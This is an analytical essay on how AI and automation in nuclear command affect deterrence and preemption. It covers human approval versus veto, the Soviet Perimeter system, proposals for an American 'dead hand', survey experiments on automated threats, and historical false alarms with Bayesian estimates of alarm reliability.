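What happens if no human acts can also change during a crisis. James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, has proposed a procedure called "decide under attack". While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would decide what the United States should do if nuclear explosions followed and the president died. The forces would respond only after confirming several explosions and waiting some hours. They would not launch without an order from the president, but once the president had ordered a response,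 the president's death would not stop it. A human would still make the decision during the crisis, whereas the designers of an automatic system write its launch rule years in advance.

The test is just as useful for the earlier links in the chain. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that American satellite alerts go to analysts at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, who pass a warning to the leadership if they believe it is authentic. In Russia, an automated warning goes to the leadership, while a duty officer reports separately and can argue for blocking it. A warning therefore stops if the American analysts stay silent, but stands if the Russian officer does. On this account, the United States requires human approval for a warning and Russia allows something closer to a human veto, even if both require human approval for a launch.

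### One force in four configurations

Suppose Norland has 50 missiles in silos, and only its president can order their launch. To keep the case simple, she has no successor, and the missiles launch directly on her electronic order, with no crews who might refuse it. Norland's satellites report missiles rising from Tarsia, but the report may be false.

| Configuration | If no human acts | Last chance for a human to stop a launch | What Tarsia gains by cutting the president off |
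|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts sensor data and the president decides | No launch | The president declines to give the order | Norland cannot retaliate |
| AI recommends a response and the president approves | No launch | The president refuses approval | Norland cannot retaliate |
| AI launches unless the president vetoes | Launch | The president vetoes before the countdown ends | Nothing, because Norland loses only its veto |
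| AI launches alone | Launch, if the programmed conditions occur | Someone decides not to activate the system | Nothing, unless Tarsia also cuts the AI's links to its sensors or missiles |

The last column shows why some governments find automation tempting. Suppose Tarsia would lose 100 if Norland struck first and 80 from Norland's retaliation if Tarsia struck first. Tarsia's preemption threshold is then 0.8. If Tarsia thinks it has an even chance of cutting off Norland's president before she can order retaliation, its expected loss from retaliation falls to 40 and its threshold to 0.4, so Norland's dependence on one person makes Tarsia readier to strike. Under a veto system or full autonomy, Tarsia's threshold stays at 0.8, provided Tarsia knows about the system and believes it works. Hruby and Miller list the fear of a dead or unreachable leader among the reasons a state might want automated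 retaliation.

This protection also increases the danger to Norland from false alarms. When the president must approve a launch, a false report causes one only if she acts on it. When she has only a veto, a false report causes a launch if a broken telephone line stops her from vetoing it. When the AI launches alone, a false report is enough to cause a launch.

Norland could name successors or build more communication links, which would reduce its dependence on one person without changing what happens when she is silent. Hruby and Miller suggest using AI to find working routes through a damaged network. They expect this to be stabilising because a state that can restore its communications has less reason to escalate quickly. McGuire argues that the United States has planned so extensively for an attack on its leaders that removing humans from the decision would add substantial risk for minimal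 benefit. A smaller state with one irreplaceable leader might not find that argument convincing.

The two approval systems have the same default and the same last chance to stop, but they give the president different starting points. When the AI only sorts data, she reads the reports and asks her officers what to do. When it recommends a response, she starts from a proposed strike. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) draws a similar line between "assistive" and "advisory" military AI, and warns that advisory systems begin to frame a commander's view before deliberation starts. The paper is about military command in general and offers no measurements for nuclear decisions. But the distinction matters in Norland if Tarsia's attack cuts the president off from her officers but not from the AI, because nobody is left to question its recommendation.

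### Common errors

To judge whether a human controls the launch decision, an analyst has to find the person whose approval or veto determines whether the order goes out. People often assume that an officer on duty at a warning centre provides this control. The Russian duty officer can argue that a warning is false, but on Hruby and Miller's account has no authority to order or forbid a launch. An officer in a missile silo may be able to refuse an order, but has no say in whether the leader gives it.

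A state could keep a promise of human control while using AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as long as it kept AI out of the decision to use the weapons. McGuire, who suggested in 2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decision-making, favors this arrangement and especially wants AI in early warning. Others read such promises as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, which McGuire calls "profoundly wrong".

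Automating part of the launch chain doesn't always move it closer to machine control. If software can transmit a launch order in seconds but only carries orders that a human has given, the missiles stay in their silos unless that human gives one.

An assessment tool fires nothing, but under launch on warning its report can start the countdown to a decision, so the most serious error is to treat it as harmless. Officers can check a report of a missile in flight, because the missile should appear on radar as well as to satellites. A prediction made before any launch is harder to check because there is no missile to detect. If the tool reports that Tarsia is about to strike, Norland's president can look for other signs of preparation, such as launchers being moved, but Tarsia may be moving them only because it fears Norland.

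## Test whether giving a machine launch authority makes a doctrine preemptive

Fully autonomous launch is probably the most dangerous use of AI in nuclear forces, and there is a serious case that it would also be the decisive step toward preemption. If no human can stop a launch, nobody can question a false warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a report of incoming American missiles as a computer error. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reports that Michael Horowitz worries about a future in which "there is no Petrov".

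Nobody could bargain with the system either. A leader on the brink of war can wait another hour, accept an explanation or decide that a small attack does not deserve a nuclear reply. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that a computer does not take the consequences of using nuclear weapons into account unless someone programs it to. If Norland and Tarsia both had such systems, each would have to fear the other's software as well as its leaders. A fault in one system could set off the other before either government understood what was happening.

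These are strong reasons not to automate a launch, but whether automation makes a doctrine preemptive depends on what triggers the system.

### What the machine waits for

Suppose Norland gives a computer authority to launch its missiles. Its engineers have to write down the conditions for a launch, and those conditions determine what kind of doctrine Norland has.

If the computer can launch only after sensors register nuclear explosions on Norland's soil, the doctrine is retaliatory. The system could still start a war by mistake, for instance after an accident at one of Norland's own weapons stores. But it gives Norland no way to fire at an enemy who is only preparing to attack.

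If the computer fires when satellites and radars report missiles in flight, Norland has automated launch on warning, which is still retaliation but more prone to false alarms.

If the computer fires when software forecasts that Tarsia is about to attack, the doctrine is preemptive by design, whatever Norland's government calls it. It would be just as preemptive if a president promised to act on the same forecast. The Soviet Union had such a forecasting program, VRYAN, which assessed the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. VRYAN did not control any missiles, but if it had, the Soviet Union would have had an automated preemptive doctrine.

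Full autonomy is not enough to make a doctrine preemptive. Automating a launch rule removes the chance that a human will depart from it, but does not change whether the rule requires an attack before launch.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came close to building a machine with the authority to launch in retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers call Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Soviet planners feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines near the coast, could kill everyone with the authority to order a reply.

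Perimeter normally lay semi-dormant, and a senior official had to switch it on in a crisis. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who helped to develop it, described what would happen next:

1. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they found any, the system checked its communication links to the war room of the General Staff.
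3. If the links worked and some time passed without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumed that someone with authority was still alive and shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Those officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

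The command rockets were modified SS-17 missiles, according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how automatic the system was. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that readings of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch every missile automatically, even if all the leaders were dead. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the same year that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a former Communist Party adviser on arms policy, said in 1993 that the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, a senior figure at a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version and that Marshal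 Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

Most of these accounts fit together if there were two designs, a fully automatic one that the military rejected and a semi-automatic one that it built. David Hoffman, who wrote the book *The Dead Hand*, says three officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether to launch the command rockets. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also says the system requires human input. Ford calls Perimeter a "killer nuclear robot", which leaves out the officers.

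On Hoffman's account, Perimeter was not fully autonomous, because the missiles would have stayed in their silos if the officers had done nothing. It delegated authority to survivors, so it is an imperfect test of how full autonomy affects a doctrine. The rejected design is a better test. As Surikov described it, that design also relied on seismic, light and radiation sensors, so it too would have responded to nuclear explosions rather than to a forecast of attack.

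Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to fire early. Without it, if a Soviet leader heard that American missiles would land in a few minutes, waiting to see whether the report was true could mean dying before anyone ordered retaliation. With it, the leader could switch the system on and wait, knowing that someone else could retaliate if the attack was real. After interviewing Yarynich and others, the journalist Nicholas Thompson concluded that the Soviets had "built a system to deter themselves" (quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). One interviewee said the point was to cool down "hotheads".

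Soviet secrecy about Perimeter fits this explanation, because a secret system can reassure its owners but cannot frighten an enemy. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who advocate a similar American system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, say that the United States did learn of Perimeter and signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. But according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The claim that Perimeter calmed its owners rests mainly on its builders' memories, which do not show that any Soviet leader ever chose to wait because of the system.

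Perimeter could ensure that someone gave the order to retaliate, but not that any missiles would be left to fire. Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had even been improved, but that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first attack. According to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, he also said that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon retaliation for "a preemptive strike doctrine". Yesin was no longer in office and was not announcing policy. But he thought Russia already had a working system for automated retaliation, and he still contemplated preemption because of the threat to the missiles.

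### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin argued for an American system because warning times were shrinking. A Soviet bomber took hours to reach the United States, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that AI then detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, the system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat", so it would not have to wait for an explosion.

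The same article treats preemption as a separate option. It describes three other ways to deal with short warning:

- building forces that can better survive a first strike, such as mobile missiles;
- placing fast-arriving weapons near adversaries to push them toward arms control;
- striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent.

Under the last policy, the authors write, "kill or be killed" would become the motto of the nuclear forces. They proposed automation as an alternative to all three policies. It was meant to respond to an attack already under way, so it did not depend on knowing the enemy's intentions beforehand.

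*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match incoming weapons to the closest chosen response and authorise the launch. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they did not.

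The authors say that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the responses. That is true of the response, but in automatic mode the software would decide whether an attack was happening, which is the decision that matters in a false alarm. Requiring the algorithms to agree offers some protection, but if they all receive the same false data, they may all detect an attack that isn't there. The proposal would automate launch on warning, which makes it more dangerous than Perimeter but not preemptive.

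Some critics doubted that warning times had shrunk as much as claimed. O'Brien (2019) noted in *Whither Skynet?* that Russia's Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres toward its target, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more time. According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, however, such weapons leave leaders less than ten minutes because they evade sensors until they are close. Both could be right about different stages of the warning. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches the glider, but the ground radars that the United States uses to confirm a satellite report may not detect the glider until late. Leaders would then get an early warning but a late confirmation, which is a poor basis for an automatic launch.

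O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a war. He argued that an enemy would feed false data to the sensors beforehand, then attack the sensors and communication networks. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that plays the board game Go at champion level, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. AI has improved greatly since 2019, so O'Brien's doubts about its abilities are dated. His point about data holds up better, since even an excellent model cannot recover a signal from a satellite that the enemy has destroyed. Horowitz likewise told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to be trained entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

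Horowitz mainly objected that the United States does not need such a system. A country with a secure second strike can tolerate shorter warning because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answer, correctly, that a second strike comes only after the first has killed a great many Americans. But an automatic launch would not save people already under incoming missiles. It could save lives only by deterring the attack or by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

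O'Brien suggested simpler ways to protect command, including more mobile command posts, sealed letters of instruction aboard missile submarines and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Peter Singer of the think tank New America told Motherboard that some of the pair's ideas "cross into bad science fictionland", though he did not think AI was the worst of them.

### How a rival would see it

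Norland's machine could also lead to preemption indirectly, by frightening Tarsia into striking first. Tarsia would do so if *q*, its estimate of the chance that Norland is about to attack, deliberately or by accident, rose above the preemption threshold, *B*/*A*. The loss from being struck first, *A*, is 100.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before automation, Tarsia puts *q* at 0.02. Its expected loss from Norland's retaliation (*B*) is 60, which allows for some chance of killing Norland's president before she can give an order. After automation, Tarsia raises *q* to 0.05 because it fears an accident, and *B* rises to 95 because killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. If Norland relies on the machine alone and Tarsia thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of disabling it, *B* falls to 4.75.

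| Norland's launch system | Chance of attack (*q*) | Threshold (*B*/*A*) | Tarsia's expected loss if it waits | Tarsia's expected loss if it strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President must give the order | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2 | 60 |
| Machine that Tarsia cannot disable | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 95 |
| Machine that Tarsia can probably disable | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 5 | 4.75 |

Automation more than doubles Tarsia's estimate of the chance of attack, but it makes striking first less attractive relative to waiting, because it adds 3 to the expected loss from waiting and 35 to the loss from striking. The difference would matter most in a severe crisis. Suppose Tarsia's leaders put the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.6. Without the machine, accidents raise the total chance of attack to about 0.61, just above the 0.60 threshold for striking, so they strike. With the machine, the total is about 0.62, but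 the threshold is 0.95, so they wait.

Tarsia is still worse off, because the machine may destroy it by accident. If the risk of an accidental launch is 5 per cent in each crisis, the chance of at least one such launch over ten crises is about 40 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent. As long as retaliation is nearly certain, Tarsia would lose more from a preventive strike (95) than it could expect to lose from accidents over those ten crises (40), though the recurring danger might tempt it to strike to remove the machine permanently.

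The last row of the table shows the danger if Tarsia can probably disable the machine. The threshold falls below *q*, and striking first looks slightly better even with no crisis under way. Tarsia might launch a cyberattack, jam the links between the computer and the missiles, or destroy the sensors. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such a capability launched a nuclear attack. Norland could keep its human chain of command as well, so that an attacker would have to defeat both it and the machine.

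Other changes would also weaken the protection that automation gives. A machine that Tarsia does not know about or believe in adds the risk of accidents without deterring anyone. If few of Norland's missiles would survive an attack, guaranteeing the launch order does little to raise *B*. Yesin made this complaint about Perimeter. And if Norland switches the machine on only in a crisis, a Tarsian government already considering an attack has a reason to strike before Norland switches it on.

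A machine that fires on a forecast of attack is the worst case for a rival, since it might attack Tarsia for moving its launchers to safety. Tarsia cannot easily find out which launch rule Norland uses, because it can count Norland's silos from space but cannot inspect Norland's code. Norland might promise that its computer waits for explosions, then install software that fires on a forecast without visibly changing its forces.

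However, a known rule can be stabilizing. An article in War on the Rocks describes Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that responds automatically to an enemy's actions. The more automatic the response, the less reason the enemy has to test the other side's resolve, and the shorter the dangerous period may be. This works only if both sides understand the rule and the box does not malfunction.

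### Automation as a means of coercion

A state might also automate its forces to make its threats more believable. If Russia threatened nuclear war over a limited conflict, NATO's leaders might suspect that Vladimir Putin would back down. They could be less sure if a computer controlled the launch. Schelling compared such moves to a game of chicken in which one driver throws out the steering wheel so that only the other driver can swerve.

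Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia. It began with Putin publicly and vaguely warning NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In the human-controlled version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on.

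The first survey covered 800 members of the public in September 2023. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. Of those who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. They also put the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher.

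In February 2024 the researchers surveyed about 1,060 more people. They removed the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. Automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line. But it did not make them significantly more likely to believe the threat. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent in the human-controlled version and 39.1 per cent in the automated one. Their views of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly between the versions either.

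Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. MPs' answers are a better guide than the public's to how a government would react, so the stronger results among the public should carry less weight.

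In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that the public's belief in the threat increased by over 13 points. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The increase in the first survey was 12.3 points, but the article describes a sample of more than 1,000 people, so its figure may come from the second survey. In the first survey, making the threat explicit mattered a good deal even without automation. The share of the public who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

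A real government would find it harder to get these results. Participants in the experiments knew that the system existed and was switched on, whereas a rival would have to rely on Moscow's claims or on spies. Russia would be unlikely to show anyone the source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and would have an incentive to bluff.

In the experiments, the motive to automate is coercion. The imaginary Russian system would have answered a conventional attack with a nuclear one, which makes it a first-use system, but it was not built to destroy NATO's weapons before NATO could use them. Such a threat might still lead the other side to preempt, since a NATO government that had decided to defend Estonia would have a strong reason to disable the system first.

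### Poseidon and other uncrewed weapons

A nuclear weapon can be uncrewed without being able to launch on its own. Every ballistic missile is uncrewed, and a human can still decide whether to fire it. The important difference is whether the weapon can attack without an order, especially if it loses contact with its commanders.

The best-known case is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo with intercontinental range, which Putin described in 2018 as an unmanned underwater vehicle. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast, though he notes disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. In August 2026 he and Schwartz listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

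Poseidon would be a poor weapon for a disarming first strike. O'Brien observes that it could hit coastal cities and ports but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. It would also be unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership there. It might destroy submarines in their bases, but not those at sea. Because it can evade missile defences, it is better suited to guaranteeing retaliation. If it works, it makes attacking Russia more dangerous, much as a missile submarine does.

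The danger would come from leaving such a weapon near an enemy's coast for a long time with nobody on board. A submarine crew that loses radio contact can look for other evidence before deciding what has happened, but an uncrewed vehicle can only follow its program. If Poseidon were programmed to attack after a long silence, a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war, but if it were programmed to stay put, an enemy could stop the attack by jamming its communications.

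Bombers present a similar choice. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. With refuelling, these could stay airborne for weeks or months, which would make them harder to destroy in a surprise attack. The United States decided against that option for its B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

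### Why most leaders would keep the decision

Horowitz argues that leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices because they want to control escalation themselves. The commentary in AI Frontiers adds that politicians usually trust their own judgment, and that an elected leader who proposed handing nuclear decisions to AI would probably lose office. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The study offers no evidence that China is moving toward handing these decisions to AI, though secret projects might not appear in such documents.

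Opinions differ on whether dictators would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers says they are even less willing than elected leaders to hand over important decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have automated a launch may be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the military, because such a leader might rather give launch authority to a computer than to a general. Ford considers autonomous nuclear weapons unlikely in general but would not "put anything past the North Koreans". North Korean law already promises an automatic strike if an attack endangers the nuclear command.

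Ford also says that even a cautious government might let AI choose and attack targets once an all-out nuclear war had begun, when each side would be trying to destroy the other's remaining weapons as quickly as possible. He compares such a system to a warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles when the crew has no time to aim. The system would be built for counterforce, but it would not be preemptive if it took over only after the war had started.

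A leader's wish to stay in control is a strong reason to reject a machine that could start a war while the leader is alive and able to decide. It is a weaker reason to reject one that acts only after the leader is dead, because that machine takes no power from the leader. Leaders are therefore most likely to accept automation that is retaliatory.

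## Compare human approval with human veto when minutes count

Leaders who insist on keeping a human in the launch decision still have to choose whether that person must approve a launch or only supervises the system and can veto one. With plenty of time, the two arrangements would be nearly equivalent, since a person who would refuse to approve a launch would also veto it. After a missile warning, though, the person may not manage to do either, and then a system that needs approval won't launch but one that only allows a veto will. People who say that human control prevents disaster often overlook this difference and treat the two as equally good.

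### How the minutes go

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimated how the American government, if it launched on warning, would spend the 30-minute flight of a Russian land-based missile.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
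| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
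| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Under this timetable, the president has about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates of less than 10 minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Once the order has gone out, nobody can cancel it, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out.

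The 15-minute flight of a submarine missile would leave the president no time to deliberate. In Blair's timetable, the steps before deliberation take 10 minutes, and those between the decision and the first launch take another five. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), warned in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that submarine missiles could also destroy many of the sensors and command posts that the rest of the process needs. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles might reach their targets undetected.

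The hurry is mainly to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. American submarines would not start firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads would already have exploded. A president who trusted the submarines could therefore let the 17th minute pass and still retaliate.

AI could shorten the first ten minutes by merging satellite data and preparing the briefing, but radar still couldn't detect the missiles until they rose above its horizon. If software cut those ten minutes to three, the president would have 14 minutes instead of seven, but only satellite data for the first half of that time. The president could use the extra minutes to question officers or call Moscow, but they would do harm if they led the president to order a launch before radar data arrived.

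Time saved after the decision is more valuable. If faster transmission and authentication cut three of the five minutes between the order and the first launch, the president could wait until the 20th minute to decide and would have three more minutes of radar data.

Faster weapons could easily use up the time AI saves. Lowther and McGiffin fear a hypersonic cruise missile that leaves six minutes of warning, which would arrive before the president in Blair's account had received a briefing. Faster recommendations could also shorten deliberation, because officers who see a proposed response in the second minute may feel they ought to answer in the third. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that speed pushes people toward quick, intuitive judgment, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. He thinks faster detection could instead make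 room for the slower, more deliberate System 2.

Congress asked for a study of how to give presidents more time. In that study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommended earlier warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications that could better survive an attack. They rejected giving up prompt launch because they thought being ready to fire quickly helps deter an attack. They also cautioned that more time is only a means to a better decision, since groupthink or bad assumptions can ruin a slow decision too.

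### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack somehow reached the live warning display at NORAD, and screens at the Pentagon also showed a massive attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him. The simulated data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives six minutes. The displays were convincing because they showed what a Soviet attack was supposed to look like, but the satellites had detected nothing.

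The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes the count was 2,020. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon 220 that had supposedly landed. Officers ended the emergency conference 32 minutes after the first false display.

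A faulty chip had been replacing zeros with twos in the messages that gave the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had stopped believing the data within minutes, for three reasons:

- the satellites and radars had detected nothing;
- the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce;
- different command posts were receiving different numbers.

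NORAD's own screen never showed the missiles, because its data came by another route. The chip failed again on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

Brzezinski may have come within a minute of waking Carter during one of these alarms. According to Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff, an aide called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that exercise tapes caused the alarm. But the numbers fit the June 1980 alarm better, as does the hour, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

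An alarm on 15 March 1980 involved real missiles. The Soviet navy fired four from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the emergency conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka. Using a second sensor to confirm that the missiles existed would not have exposed this error.

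Stanislav Petrov had less information when he dismissed a Soviet alarm on 26 September 1983. Satellites that had entered service that year reported one American launch, then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", he told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). Forden, Podvig and Postol think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). He could not be sure he was right until 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

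Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alert. He believed that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly. He also knew that ground radar had not confirmed a launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). But the radars could detect missiles only about halfway through their flight, so the lack of confirmation in the first five minutes proved very little. Petrov relied mostly on his idea of how the Americans would fight and on his distrust of a new system.

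It is unclear how much depended on Petrov. The alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, said Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. The BBC's article, however, calls retaliation "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. If Dvorkin is right, the rule about waiting for radar was at least as important a safeguard as Petrov.

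Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, and their figures support them. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, which brings in commanders such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts five because it includes the 6 June alarm. None reached the final level, which includes the president. But the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

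AI might have caught some of these errors. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings, which can reveal faulty equipment, and a machine-learning program that uses speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. The June 1980 error would have been easy to catch with the first kind of software. The November 1979 error would have been harder to catch because the false data came from a simulated attack, and it might have perfectly matched what software trained on simulated attacks had learned to identify as an attack.

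### How far to believe an alarm

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm means a real attack is then

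*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. In peacetime, the chance of an attack might be one in a million per day. Over a million such days, leaders could expect one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand per day. Over a million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would still produce only about 100 false alarms, so an alarm from the same equipment would now have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. Petrov said he had thought the odds were 50–50, which with this equipment would imply a daily chance of attack of about one in 10,000.

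The 91 per cent figure depends on the assumption that a crisis makes attacks more likely without making false alarms more common. That is doubtful, because in a crisis each side moves its forces and may test missiles, and tired officers misread what they see. If false alarms became ten times as common, the probability would fall to about 50 per cent.

Waiting for a second sensor can change the estimated probability of an attack far more than spending longer on the first sensor's data. Suppose ground radar would miss a real attack only 1 per cent of the time. If the radar detects nothing when the missiles should be in view, the probability of an attack falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. This calculation assumes that the radar and the satellites fail independently, so it would not hold if both sent their data through the same broken computer or the same AI model.

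Even if AI cut false alarms to one in 100,000 days, a peacetime alarm would have only a 9 per cent chance of being real. A leader who heard that the new system was ten times as reliable might think an alarm much more likely to be real than that.

### Thirty years of false alarms

The difference between approval and veto is easiest to see over a long period. Assume a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious false alarm, meaning one that reaches the person who must decide. That is about one per decade, a more pessimistic rate than in the previous example. Assume too that a human who must approve a launch wrongly does so in 1 per cent of these alarms, while a human with a veto stops the launch in time in 80 per cent. If *m* is the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.1*m*)³⁰.

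| Degree of control | Chance that a false alarm leads to a launch | Chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 1% | 3% |
| Human veto | 20% | 45% |
| Neither | 100% | 96% |

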